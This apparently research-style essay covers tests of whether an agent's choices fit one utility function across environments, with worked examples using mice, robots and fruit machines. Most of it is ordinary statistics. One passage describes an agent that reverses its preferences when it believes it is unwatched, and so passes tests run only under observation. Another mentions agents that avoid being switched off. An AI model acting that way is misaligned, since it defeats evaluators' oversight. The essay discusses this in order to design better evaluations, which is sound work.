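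The size of $\beta$ may differ between environments even if the agent's utility function is the same, because the agent may be more skilled in one than in another. Suppose a mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time in one environment and always in the other. With one $\beta$ for both, the best shared prediction is 90 per cent, and the loss is 0.150 nats even though the mouse wants cheese in both environments.

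We can avoid this by giving each environment its own $\beta$ and forbidding negative values. But in an environment where the mouse avoids cheese, $\beta$ can then fall to 0, and the shared function predicts nothing there without being penalised. MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version of MEG, which gives a negative score to a policy that does worse than random. We can instead add up these signed scores and choose the function with the highest total. That total is not the predictive accuracy of any model, but it separates reversed preferences from differences in skill.

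| Behaviour in the two environments | Separate fits | Loss, one $\beta$ | Loss, own $\beta \ge 0$ | Loss, signed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks cheese 80% of the time in both | 0.385 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seeks it 80% of the time, then avoids it 80% | 0.385 | 0.385 | 0.193 | 0.385 |
| Seeks it 80% of the time, then always | 0.886 | 0.150 | 0 | 0 |
| Moves at random in both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows why we should report the accuracy of the separate fits along with the loss. For a mouse that moves at random, the loss is zero because even the separate fits predict its moves no better than chance.

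The version with its own $\beta$ for each environment is closely related to the Houtman-Maks index. Take a robot that always touches red in nine mazes and always touches blue in a tenth, with both balloons equally far away. The separate fits total 6.93 nats. With a separate $\beta$ for each maze, a shared preference for red keeps 6.24 of them, or 90 per cent, which is also the robot's Houtman-Maks score. With a single $\beta$, it keeps only 53 per cent, because the one exception means that $\beta$ has to allow for mistakes in every maze. If the robot touches red in five mazes and blue in five, a shared function keeps half with separate $\beta$ values and nothing with a single $\beta$.

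### Measuring the loss in practice

The loss depends on which outcomes we choose, even more than MEG does. Suppose a mouse gets cheese by pressing the left lever in one environment and the right lever in another, and it always presses the correct one. The loss is 0 if the outcome is whether the mouse gets cheese, but 1.39 nats if the outcome is which lever it presses, because it then seems to prefer a different lever in each environment.

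Within one environment, looking at the levers would have done no harm. MacDermott and colleagues prove that an agent is at least as goal-directed towards an intermediate step as towards a later outcome, if its actions affect the outcome only through that step. Their proof sets the utility of each step to the expected utility of what follows it. If a step leads to different outcomes in different environments, no single utility for that step will be right in all of them.

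Mistaken beliefs can also reduce predictive accuracy. If a mouse thinks the levers still work as they did before a change, it will press the wrong one and appear to dislike cheese. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines how uncertainty about an agent's model of the world limits what we can predict about its choices in a changed environment. Unless experimenters know what the agent believes, they can't tell from the loss of accuracy whether its goal changed or its beliefs were false.

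Chance also produces losses, because separate functions can fit accidental differences. Suppose a mouse has an 80 per cent chance of reaching the cheese in both environments, but reaches it in nine of ten runs in the first and seven of ten in the second. With one $\beta$, the loss over all twenty runs is 0.65 nats. The loss would be 3.85 nats for a mouse that went to the cheese eight times in the first environment and avoided it eight times in the second. Fitting the functions on some runs and scoring them on others would remove this advantage of the separate functions.

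Environments with more decisions have more influence on the overall fit, since every decision adds to it. Dividing each environment's fit by its number of decisions would weight the environments more equally.

In larger environments, the search for the best utility function may be the biggest source of error. Missing the best shared function makes the loss look larger than it is, while missing the best separate functions makes it look smaller. In CliffWorld with a single goal square, the search fell 3.5 nats short of the true reward, which is nine times the entire loss for the mouse that reversed its preference.

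## How does the choice of environments change the result?

Suppose a robot prefers red balloons to blue, blue to green, and green to red. No utility function that distinguishes the colours explains these preferences, but an experimenter who only offers red against blue will see consistent choices. All the measures so far have this limitation. The exact test intersects the sets of reward functions only for the environments the experimenter tried, and MEG covers only situations the agent encounters. To interpret a score, we need to know how an agent without a single utility function would have scored in the same environments.

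### Overlap between choices

If an agent's actions are independent once we know its utility function $U$, their total correlation is the overlap in what they reveal about $U$:

$$\mathrm{TC} = \sum_i I(A_i; U) - I(A_1, \dots, A_n; U)$$

It is large when the actions reveal the same facts about $U$ several times over, and zero when each action reveals something new.

This overlap identity holds for any common cause, whether or not it is a utility function. Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014) published this general form in *Discovering Structure in High-Dimensional Data Through Correlation Explanation* and used it to search for unknown causes. In one test, they ran their program on about 10,000 people's ratings of fifty statements such as "I am the life of the party". Without any information about personality theory, the program sorted the statements into five groups, which matched the five traits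 the survey's designers meant to measure.

Suppose an agent chooses between $a$ and $b$, between $c$ and $d$, and between $e$ and $f$. If all 720 rankings of the six options are equally likely, each choice gives 1 bit of information about the ranking and the three together give 3 bits, so the overlap is 0. Each of the eight possible patterns of choices fits 90 rankings, so no agent could fail the test.

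The table compares this with other sets of choices, for an agent that makes no mistakes and an observer who considers all rankings equally likely.

| Choices offered | Number of choices | Patterns that fit a ranking | Total correlation (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ or $b$, $c$ or $d$, $e$ or $f$ | 3 | 8 of 8 | 0 |
| All pairs of 3 options | 3 | 6 of 8 | 0.415 |
| All pairs of 4 options | 6 | 24 of 64 | 1.415 |
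| All pairs of 10 options | 45 | 3.6 million of 35 trillion | 23.2 |
| $a$ or $b$, 45 times | 45 | 2 of 35 trillion | 44 |

Forty-five choices can cover every pair among ten options, or every pair within fifteen separate sets of three options. With the fifteen sets, the total correlation would be only 6.2 bits. Comparing ten options is much better, because each new choice then shares an option with many earlier ones.

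Offering the same pair 45 times, as in the red and blue balloon mazes, produces the most overlap but tests only one preference. A robot could pass with a firm preference for red over blue and no stable preferences among other colours, so an experimenter who only maximised total correlation would end up with a very narrow test.

Choices can also overlap without any possibility of contradiction. Suppose the agent chooses between $a$ and $b$, $b$ and $c$, and $c$ and $d$. Every pattern of choices fits some ranking, because a contradiction needs a loop of comparisons and these form a chain. The total correlation is still 0.175 bits, because some patterns fit more rankings than others. An agent that picks $a$, $b$ and $c$ is consistent, but its choices fit only one of the 24 rankings. Its pointwise score is −1.58 bits, because separate rankings would produce those choices three times as often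 as a shared one. If the experimenter offers all six pairs of the four options, an agent with the same ranking scores +1.415 bits.

### How often would random choices pass?

Coin flips pass the three-choice test 75 per cent of the time. The negative log of that pass rate, $-\log_2 0.75 = 0.415$, equals the test's total correlation because each single choice is equally likely to go either way and each consistent pattern is equally likely.

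In general, let $q$ be the probability that an agent passes the exact test if it draws a new utility function from the prior in every environment. Then

$$\mathrm{TC} \ge -\log_2 q$$

To prove this, let $P$ be the probability of a pattern under a shared utility function and $Q$ its probability under separate ones. The total correlation is the average of $\log_2 (P/Q)$, so its negative is the average of $\log_2 (Q/P)$. An average of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average, and the average of $Q/P$ over the patterns that a shared function can produce is $q$. So if the total correlation is 0, then $q = 1$, and an agent that changes its goal in every environment always passes.

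Economists have long used a similar check. Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, compared real shoppers with imaginary ones who choose at random among all the combinations of goods that use up their budget. The power of a test is the probability that a shopper choosing at random fails it. By this definition, the three-choice test has a power of 25 per cent, and the test with all pairs of four options has a power of 62.5 per cent.

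In *Properties of a measure of predictive success*, Selten (1991) argued for scoring a theory by the share of subjects who behave as it predicts minus the share of possible outcomes it allows. If 80 per cent of agents pass the three-choice test, the theory that agents have consistent rankings scores $0.80 - 0.75 = 0.05$. If only 60 per cent pass the test with four options, it scores $0.60 - 0.375 = 0.225$. The lower pass rate is better evidence for the theory because the four-option test is harder to pass.

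Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?*, applied Selten's measure to purchase data. They warn that data may pass a test of rational choice because the test's conditions are "so undemanding that almost anything goes". They found that accounting for this can radically change how successful economic theory appears.

*The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013) treats power as a property of an experiment's design. It notes that tests on household spending may be weak, because incomes grow from year to year while relative prices hardly change. A household that gets richer at constant prices can never fail these tests. It could not have afforded this year's purchases last year, so last year's choice doesn't show that it preferred something else to them.

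Uniformly random choice is sometimes the wrong comparison. Andreoni and colleagues also draw random choices from those people actually made under each budget, which gives a matched baseline like the shuffled policies described earlier. They compare an experiment on sharing money with one on gambles. The gambling experiment exposed more contradictions, but they argue that the sharing experiment could be considered more efficient, because its subjects' choices clustered around the points where the budget lines cross. The number of contradictions an experiment finds is therefore a poor measure of how well its designers chose the budgets.

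An agent may also be only partly erratic. Hjertstrand's *Power Against Random Expenditure Allocation for Revealed Preference Tests* (2021) measures power against shoppers who allocate only a fraction of their spending at random. We can do the same for the three-choice test. An agent that flips a coin for a fraction $f$ of its choices, and otherwise follows a ranking, fails with probability $\frac{f}{2}\left(1 - \frac{f}{2}\right)$. This is 19 per cent if $f$ is 0.5 but only 9 per cent if $f$ is 0.2, so three choices are too few to detect an agent that is erratic a fifth of the time.

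### Finding the utility function

Finding out what an agent wants requires different environments from testing whether it has a single utility function. Amin and Singh studied the first problem, assuming that the agent always acts optimally for some reward function. They distinguish two reasons why its behaviour may not identify that function.

Representational unidentifiability arises when two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh also include constant functions in this category, since no behaviour can rule them out. Experimental unidentifiability arises when two reward functions would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in any tried so far. Suppose a robot always takes the shortest path to a square $x$. It may value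 only $x$, or it may also value another square $y$ a little. A maze in which $x$ is far away and $y$ is close can distinguish these two possibilities.

Some environments are more informative than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two grids with the same kinds of squares in different layouts. Every reward function that fits optimal behaviour in the first grid also fits optimal behaviour in the second, but some that fit the second do not fit the first.

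Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who can build any environment can eliminate experimental unidentifiability with only $O(\log(d/\epsilon))$ environments. Here $d$ is the number of states and $\epsilon$ is the largest acceptable error, with rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

The method starts with a knockout tournament. The experimenter pairs up the states and builds an environment in which the agent can stay in a state or move to its partner, so that its policy reveals which of the two it prefers. One environment can hold all the pairs, and each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. A similar tournament finds the worst state.

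The experimenter then measures the remaining states with gambles. In each state, the agent can either stay or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability $p$ and to the worst otherwise. If it stays when $p = 0.5$, the state's reward is at least 0.5, and the next gamble uses $p = 0.75$. If it takes that gamble, the reward is between 0.5 and 0.75, and the next gamble uses $p = 0.625$. With 100 states, 7 environments are enough to find the best state, 7 more to find the worst, and another 7 to measure all the other rewards to within 0.01.

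However, the robot's answers to the gambles can never contradict each other. Each answer halves the range of possible rewards for one state, and some reward is always left in the range. Even if the robot flipped a coin for each of the 686 answers about the other 98 states, some reward function would fit them all, and the experimenter would assign rewards with a precision of 0.01 to a robot that had no reward function. The knockout tournament for the best state can't reveal a contradiction either, because a state that loses never competes again. The robot can contradict itself only between parts of the procedure, for example by preferring one state to another in the tournament and then ranking them the other way round in its answers to the gambles.

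The overlap identity explains why. If the remaining rewards are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, each answer gives a full bit of information about $U$ that no other answer gives. Yes-or-no answers cannot provide information about $U$ any faster than this, and the total correlation is 0. Environments that identify a utility function this efficiently therefore cannot expose incoherence.

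### Choosing among mazes

Most experimenters cannot build arbitrary environments. For them, Amin and Singh propose a greedy method. At each step, it picks the available environment guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of the remaining reward functions, whatever the agent does. They prove that the method's guarantee nearly matches that of the best strategy, though it uses more environments by a logarithmic factor.

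Amin and Singh tested an approximate version of the greedy method in simulated mazes on a 10 by 10 grid, where the experimenter could choose only the walls. One square gave a reward of 10, five gave 1 and the rest gave nothing. They measured the largest error in the estimated reward of any square. With a single maze, this error was more than 5, even for the best of 100 random mazes. After 25 mazes, it was 0.27 with the greedy method and 0.97 with the better of two methods that picked mazes at random. The greedy method reached an error of about 0.97 after only 16 mazes.

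The greedy method would be a bad way to look for incoherence. Suppose an optimal agent would make the same moves in some maze under all the remaining reward functions. Observing an optimal agent there would rule out none of these functions, so the greedy method would not prioritise that maze. But if the agent makes a different move there, no reward function is consistent with all its behaviour, so a maze that can't help identify a reward function can still reveal incoherence.

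We can get both benefits by using some environments to estimate the utility function and others to test its predictions. For example, we can use a robot's first choice between red and blue to estimate which it prefers, and its later choices between them to test that estimate. The later choices add no information about a coherent robot's preferences, but an incoherent robot might contradict its first choice.

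### How different must two environments be?

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact condition for two environments to identify a reward function. They consider agents that value variety as well as reward, so that every action has some probability. For such an agent, a reward function $r$ explains a policy $\pi$ if

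$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, v(s')$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight the agent puts on variety and $v(s)$ is the value of state $s$. For any choice of the values $v$, this formula gives a reward function that fits the policy. Observing one environment therefore leaves one unknown number for each state.

With two environments, the formula must give the same $r$ in both. This produces a system of linear equations for the two sets of values, $2|S|$ unknowns in all, where $|S|$ is the number of states. The reward function is then identifiable up to a constant if and only if

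$$\operatorname{rank} \begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_{|A|}} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_{|A|}} \end{pmatrix} = 2|S| - 1$$

Each row of blocks belongs to one action, with the first environment's transition probabilities on the left and the second's on the right. The rank, which is the number of independent equations, is one less than the number of unknowns because adding a constant to every reward never changes behaviour.

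Two similar environments can meet this condition. In one experiment, Rolland and colleagues used two versions of a grid of 100 squares. The agent's moves had a random result 40 per cent of the time in one version and 20 per cent in the other, and this difference was enough to recover the reward function. Changing only the discount factor was also enough.

Rolland and colleagues assume that the agents in both environments share a reward function. We can instead treat this as a hypothesis and count the conditions it places on the agents' behaviour. With four actions in each of 100 squares, a policy has 300 free probabilities, so two policies have 600. A shared reward function has 400 values, of which 399 matter, so the two policies must satisfy 201 conditions for one reward function to explain both. If the environments were identical, the policies would have to be the same, which imposes 300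 conditions. More similar environments therefore provide more checks but reveal less about the reward function. Identical environments test only whether the agent behaves the same way twice, which it can do out of habit.

These figures are for reward functions that can depend on actions as well as states. If the reward depends only on the state, the shared reward function has 99 values that matter, and the two slippery grids provide 501 checks. Restricting what the utility function can depend on therefore makes the test stricter without adding environments.

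Experimenters often have to estimate the transition probabilities, and small errors can make the rank look higher than it is. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a stricter condition for this case. The second-smallest singular value of the matrix, which measures how far the matrix is from losing another independent equation, must exceed $\epsilon \sqrt{2|A|}$ times the larger discount factor, where $\epsilon$ bounds the error in the transition matrices. With four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the singular value must exceed about 2.5 times that error bound.

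A graded version of the condition uses principal angles, which generalise the angle between two lines. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the larger the second principal angle between two environments' dynamics, the better a reward function learned from them transfers to new environments. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), diverse environments allow a reward function to transfer broadly, while very similar ones guarantee only that it transfers locally.

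Rolland and colleagues prove that if part of the state changes regardless of what the agent does, the agent's behaviour can never fully identify its reward function, however many environments it is observed in. In a grid with random wind, they could not recover the true rewards, but after observing agents under four wind patterns, they could predict optimal behaviour under any other pattern. The remaining uncertainty about the rewards did not affect which behaviour was optimal, so an experimenter could still have tested whether a new policy fitted the same reward function.

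### Observers who don't know what the actions do

All these calculations assume that the observer knows how actions change states. If not, a perfectly coherent agent can look random.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider an observer who knows the agent's reward function but thinks all possible transition probabilities are equally likely. They prove that, for any non-constant reward function over states, each of the $m^n$ deterministic policies is equally likely to be the optimal one, where $n$ is the number of states and $m$ is the number of actions.

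The proof works by relabelling actions. Starting with an environment where one policy is optimal, we can make any other policy optimal by swapping the effects of the two policies' actions in each state where they differ. Swapping doesn't change the volume of a set of environments, so each policy is optimal in the same volume of them. With $n$ states and $m$ actions, learning which policy is optimal therefore provides $n \log_2 m$ bits of information about the environment, or 20 bits for ten states and four actions.

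Harwood and colleagues do not discuss what this implies for coherence. If all $m^n$ policies are equally likely, the agent's actions in different states are independent and uniformly random for this observer, so their total correlation is 0. The same is true of its actions in different environments, if each environment's transition probabilities are independent of the others'. The distribution is also the same for every non-constant reward function, so the observer can learn nothing about what the agent wants from its actions alone. Every term in the overlap identity is therefore 0.

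Suppose an experimenter randomly rewires a robot's two levers every day, separately in each room, and the robot always pulls the lever that takes it to room $a$. The lever pulls alone will look random, but an observer who knows the wiring or records where the robot goes will see the same choice every time. We should therefore describe actions by their results before calculating how much information they share.

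The theorem covers optimal agents that have no memory and always know which state they are in, and it holds for any prior that stays the same when we relabel the actions in any state. Real observers usually know more than such a prior allows. For example, an observer might not know which lever leads to room $a$, but expect it to be the same lever in both rooms. The robot's actions in the two rooms would then share 1 bit of information about the wiring, even if the observer already knew what the robot wanted, so that bit would not be evidence of a shared goal.

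### When most goals favour the same action

An environment can also be uninformative because the same action is best under nearly every utility function. Suppose the left door of a maze leads to a single balloon, and the right door leads to 99 balloons of other colours, any one of which the robot can take. If all rankings of the 100 colours are equally likely, the right door is better under 99 per cent of them. The choice of door has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so it can't reveal more than that about the robot's preferences.

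If the robot goes right in ten such mazes, always with the same colour on the left, its pointwise score is only 0.13 bits. If each maze has a different colour on the left, going right every time scores just below zero. By comparison, a robot that never makes mistakes would score 9 bits for touching red in ten mazes with equidistant red and blue balloons.

In this last case, the two ways of measuring how demanding a test is give opposite results. The robot contradicts itself if it goes left more than once, since it can have only one favourite colour. A robot that flips coins passes only 1.1 per cent of the time, so the test is excellent by Bronars's standard. But a robot that draws a new ranking of the colours in every maze passes 99.6 per cent of the time. The test can therefore detect a robot that ignores its preferences, but it is almost useless for detecting one whose preferences keep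 changing.

The same applies to actions that help with almost any goal, such as gathering resources or avoiding being switched off. Safety researchers may worry about these actions most, but they are weak evidence that an agent has one particular goal in different environments, because agents with many different goals would take them. How the agent uses its resources is more informative. Likewise, in the mazes, the experimenter should record which balloon the robot picks after it goes through the right door.

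### Is coherence relative to a frame of reference?

The results in this section depend on choices that the experimenter makes. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this is true of agency in general. They take an agent to be something that has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, originates its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that we can assess each of these four properties only relative to some prior commitment, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame.

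We could draw the boundary between an agent and its surroundings in different places, for example by counting a stick in a person's hand as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Whether something is the source of an action depends on which variables we include in a causal model. We could describe even a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees as wanting that temperature, so we need a principle that excludes meaningless goals. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

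Abel and colleagues argue for this philosophically, without a proof or a formal definition of a frame. When we measure coherence, the frame includes the boundary of the agent, the list of outcomes, the prior over utility functions, the assumed planner and the set of environments. Changing any of these can change the score. For example, a taxi driver who goes wherever a dispatcher directs may seem to want a different destination on every trip. If we draw the boundary around the driver and the dispatcher together, the same trips may all serve the goal of earning money.

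Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, though they suggest looking for principles that would justify one frame over another. The purpose of the measurement often provides such a principle. An experimenter who wants to know whether a delivery robot will pursue the same goal in new cities should test it in environments that resemble those cities. Once the frame is fixed, whether the robot's choices fit one utility function is a matter of fact, and two experimenters who use the same frame should agree.

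### Choosing and reporting a set of environments

The experimenter can do most of this work before the agent acts. They first list the outcomes and choose environments in which those outcomes recur, so that the comparisons form loops or repeat one another. They then simulate two kinds of incoherent agent, one that acts at random and one that draws a new utility function from the prior in every environment. If either kind often passes the test, the environments need to share more outcomes.

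For an agent that makes no mistakes and chooses between pairs of options, testing all 21 pairs of seven options is enough to bring the pass rate of both kinds below 1 per cent. Using separate sets of three options would take 17 sets, or 51 choices.

If an agent makes mistakes, the experimenter needs a measure that tolerates some of them. An agent that errs one time in ten has only an 11 per cent chance of making 21 choices without a mistake. For such an agent, the experimenter can use the Houtman-Maks index or the pointwise score, and compare the result with the range of results from the simulated incoherent agents.

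The environments should also differ in whatever might affect the agent's goal. Suppose an agent ranks three options one way when it thinks it is being watched and the opposite way when it doesn't. It will pass any number of tests run only under observation. To detect the reversal, the experimenter has to offer the same pairs of options in both situations.

It also helps to hold out some environments. The experimenter fits a utility function to the agent's behaviour in the rest, then uses it to predict what the agent will do in the held-out ones. The best environments to hold out are those where the same action is optimal under every utility function that still fits, but not under many of those already ruled out.

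The report should describe the environments, including what each action does, and state the list of outcomes, the prior and the planner. It should also give the simulated agents' results next to the real agent's. An experimenter might write that all 21 of an agent's choices among seven outcomes fitted one ranking, and that 0.24 per cent of agents that drew a new random ranking for each choice would have done as well.

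## When does mutual information give the wrong verdict?

Mutual information can give the wrong verdict on whether agents behave consistently across two contexts. An experimenter who has many agents can use it without fitting any utility functions, by recording what each agent does in both contexts and estimating how much information the records share. Suppose a kitchen and a garden each have a vending machine with a left and a right button, one of which delivers an apple and the other a banana, and each of many robots uses both machines once. The mutual information between the two choices can be 0 when every robot is consistent and 1 bit when none is.

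### Agents that are all alike

If every robot wants an apple and gets one from both machines, the mutual information between the two outcomes is 0 bits, as it is for the single robot that always touches red. Copies of a single trained model have the same problem, even if each copy makes independent mistakes.

Mutual information is also low in nearly uniform populations. If 99 robots out of 100 want apples and one wants bananas, the mutual information between outcomes is only 0.08 bits, even though all 100 robots are perfectly consistent. We can correct for this by dividing by the entropy of a single outcome, which is also 0.08 bits, to get a score of 1. But the score then depends on one robot, and if all the robots want apples, it is undefined because we divide 0 by 0.

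It is better to make the agents differ, for example by training them on different rewards. The experimenter could also tell half the robots to get apples and half to get bananas, but 1 bit of mutual information would then show that the instruction works in both contexts, not that the robots have stable preferences of their own. If there is only one kind of agent, the experimenter can still use the pointwise score with an even prior and the loss from sharing one utility function, since neither needs a varied population.

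### Habits that look like goals

Suppose the left button delivers apples on both machines. Half the robots always press left and half always press right, whatever the buttons do. Their presses in the kitchen and the garden share 1 bit of mutual information, and so do the fruits they get. A population in which half the robots want apples and half want bananas would produce the same data.

The experimenter can tell the two populations apart by flipping a coin for each robot at each machine to decide which button delivers the apple, and showing the robot the result. Robots that always press left now get a random fruit, so their outcomes share 0 bits. Robots that want a particular fruit press whichever button delivers it, so their outcomes still share 1 bit and their presses share 0.

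Each robot needs its own coin flips. If one flip set the kitchen machine for every robot and another set the garden machine, all the left-pressers might get apples in the kitchen and bananas in the garden, while the right-pressers got the reverse. These habit-followers' kitchen and garden outcomes would again share 1 bit of mutual information.

In a mixed population, mutual information is low both between outcomes and between button presses. If half the robots follow habits and half seek fruit, 75 per cent of them get the same fruit twice and 75 per cent press the same button twice. The mutual information is then 0.19 bits in both cases.

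Unlike the device rules of Orseau and colleagues, this method needs no list of possible habits, but it only removes habits that depend on what the experimenter randomises. If the apple button is always green, a robot that always presses green buttons will look like an apple-seeker. The method also requires the robots to understand the machines. Suppose each fruit-seeker works out the wiring only half the time, independently at each machine, and otherwise presses at random. The mutual information between the outcomes is then only 0.05 bits, although every robot has a firm preference.

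Regular behaviour can produce a lot of shared information even when no goal causes it. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an algorithm that trains simulated robots to increase both their reward and the total correlation within their own trajectories. Their movements were more periodic and easier to compress than those of robots trained with other methods, and the robots coped better with noise and with changes in how their surroundings worked. A steady gait is useful, but it would give a robot a high total correlation wherever it was walking.

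### Preferences that reverse

Mutual information can't distinguish a preference that stays the same across environments from one that reverses, as with the robots that switched colours between odd and even mazes. If half the robots take an apple in the kitchen and a banana in the garden, and the other half do the reverse, the mutual information between the kitchen and garden choices is 1 bit. It would also be 1 bit if half the robots took apples in both places and the other half took bananas in both.

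Mutual information depends only on the probabilities, not on the labels, so swapping the words "apple" and "banana" in the garden records doesn't change it. With three fruits, there are six ways to match each choice in the kitchen to a different choice in the garden. All six give 1.58 bits if the fruits are equally popular, but only one means the robots want the same thing in both places.

The simplest remedy is to report how often the outcomes agree. The table shows this rate for several populations, with the buttons randomised separately for each robot.

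| Population | Bits shared by presses | Bits shared by outcomes | Same fruit twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half always press left, half always press right | 0 or 1, see below | 0 | 50% |
| Half want apples, half want bananas | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| The same, but every robot reverses in the garden | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Half of each kind reverse, half do not | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| All want apples | 0 | 0 | 100% |

In the first row, the mutual information between the presses is 1 bit if we pool the two groups of robots, and 0 if we analyse either group separately, because the robots within a group are all alike.

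The pointwise score also distinguishes agreement from reversal, because we calculate it assuming a shared utility function. If we expect one mistake in ten and consider both preferences equally likely, a robot that gets the same fruit twice scores +0.71 bits and one that gets different fruits scores −1.47 bits.

In the fourth row, each robot follows a definite rule, but the outcomes have no mutual information and agree half the time, as they would if the robots had flipped coins. Repeating the test reveals the difference. If every robot uses each machine twice, the four outcomes have a total correlation of 2 bits, compared with 0 for coin flips, because each robot makes the same choice both times it uses a machine.

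### Is a reversal incoherent?

A robot that always takes apples in the kitchen and bananas in the garden might have no single utility function, or it might have one that takes location into account. The forum post *Contra “Strong Coherence”* (DragonGod, 2023) argues that context-dependent preferences are normal for intelligent systems. DragonGod calls a system strongly coherent if its decisions approximately maximise the expected value of a single fixed utility function over states, and argues that humans and other animals are not strongly coherent and that AI systems produced by deep learning probably won't be either.

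The alternative comes from shard theory, an account of how learning systems acquire values. It treats values as context-dependent influences on decisions. *Is “Strong Coherence” Anti-Natural?*, a follow-up post, explains that these "shards" are learned rules of thumb that activate more strongly in situations like those where they were rewarded before. DragonGod's main evidence is that evolution selected animals for reproductive success, but mammals seem to value play, friendship and love for their own sake. DragonGod describes the argument as speculation held with low confidence.

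Several replies to DragonGod dispute what follows from this. One commenter expects a sufficiently intelligent agent to notice its mess of context-dependent influences and turn them into something more like a utility function, to get more of what it wants. DragonGod answered that this assumes the conclusion, and said they would refuse a pill that made them a utility maximiser. Another commenter pointed out that agents with changeable values could still build machines with fixed goals. DragonGod doubted that anyone knows how to design a competent machine of this kind, and the commenter replied that people might learn how. These objections weaken the prediction about future AI more than the description of animals.

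A third commenter suggested a compromise that is more useful for measurement. An agent's values may depend on context but conflict less as the agent becomes more coherent. The agent may resolve the conflicts it notices without ever adopting one utility function for all contexts.

We can test whether an agent's values conflict across contexts by having it choose in one context what it will get in another. Suppose a robot in the kitchen can pack one fruit to eat later in the garden. If it has a single utility function that values eating apples in the kitchen and bananas in the garden, it will pack a banana. If being in the kitchen makes it want apples, it will pack an apple, and may then pay to exchange it when it reaches the garden. Both kinds of robot make the same choices when they eat the fruit immediately, so no measure based only on those choices can distinguish them.

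Allowing the utility function to include context also makes the test easier to pass. Suppose a robot chooses between two fruits in five kitchens and five gardens. Of the 1,024 possible patterns of choices, only two fit a fixed preference, and four fit a preference that may differ between kitchens and gardens. For a robot that never makes mistakes, a pattern that fits a fixed preference scores 9 bits under the fixed-preference hypothesis and 8 under the one that allows context. If all ten places count as different contexts, every pattern fits and every score is 0. An experimenter can therefore allow a few kinds of context, provided each covers several environments and the experimenter names them before seeing the choices.

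### Shared observations

Agents' choices can also depend on each other because the agents have seen the same thing. Suppose a sign recommends a fruit at random each day, and every robot follows it at both machines. Over many days, the outcomes in the kitchen and the garden have 1 bit of mutual information, even though the robots are identical and have no preference between the fruits. A shared prompt can have the same effect on language models.

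To fix this, we condition on the observation. We calculate the mutual information separately for the apple days and the banana days, then average the two results, weighting each by the number of robots tested. Here both results are 0, so the sign explains all the dependence.

Conditioning can also increase mutual information, as Harder and colleagues note about actions and the state of the world. With randomised buttons, the fruit-seeking robots' presses share 0 bits, but they share 1 bit once we know how each machine was wired. The habit-followers' presses share 1 bit either way. Because both groups share 1 bit when we condition on the wiring, this can't replace comparing the outcomes.

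We should condition only on things the agents could observe before they acted. If an experimenter analyses only the robots that collected two different fruits, the outcomes will have 1 bit of mutual information even if every robot flipped a coin at each machine.

### Small samples

So far, we have assumed that the experimenter knows the true probabilities, but in practice they have to estimate them. The simplest method is to count how often each combination of actions occurs and put those frequencies into the formula for mutual information. This estimate is usually too high. If 50 agents act independently, some combinations will by chance be slightly more common than expected, and the formula counts these chance differences as mutual information.

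Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the size of the error from an older result about entropy. With $k$ possible values and $N$ observations, the simple estimate of entropy is too low by about $(k-1)/2N$ nats. The joint entropy has $|X||Y|$ possible values, where $|X|$ and $|Y|$ are the numbers of actions in the two contexts, so its estimate is too low by more than those of the separate entropies combined. Subtracting it leaves an upward bias of about

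$$\frac{(|X|-1)(|Y|-1)}{2N}$$

For two contexts with four actions each and 50 agents, the bias is 0.09 nats, or 0.13 bits. Conditioning on an observation with five equally common values splits the agents into groups of ten and raises the bias to about 0.65 bits.

Bâ illustrates the problem with simulated insurance data on drivers' ages and the severity of their claims. The true mutual information was 0.0097 nats, but with 100 drivers the bias was about 0.03 nats, three times as large. Subtracting the expected bias brought the average estimate close to the true value. *Understanding confounding effects in linguistic coordination* (2014) uses another correction, which estimates the bias by drawing new datasets at random from the original one and comparing their entropies with the original's.

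The bias is far worse for total correlation across many contexts. Suppose 50 robots each flip a fair coin in each of ten mazes, so the true total correlation is 0. There are 1,024 possible patterns, but 50 robots can produce at most 50, so the estimated joint entropy can't exceed 5.6 bits, although the true value is 10. The estimated total correlation is therefore about 4.3 bits. The simple correction fails here too, because it would subtract more than 14 bits.

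### Is the dependence real?

Even after the average error is corrected, a particular result may still be due to chance. With four actions in each context and 50 agents, a standard large-sample approximation predicts that independent choices will give an estimate above 0.24 bits about 5 per cent of the time. But 50 agents spread over 16 combinations is a small sample for this approximation.

A permutation test avoids the approximation. The experimenter keeps the kitchen records in order, repeatedly shuffles the garden records among the agents, and recalculates the mutual information after each shuffle. If the original estimate is higher than all of 99 shuffled ones, the p-value is 0.01. *Nonparametric independence testing via mutual information* (2017) proves that a test of this kind keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen level, for any number of shuffles.

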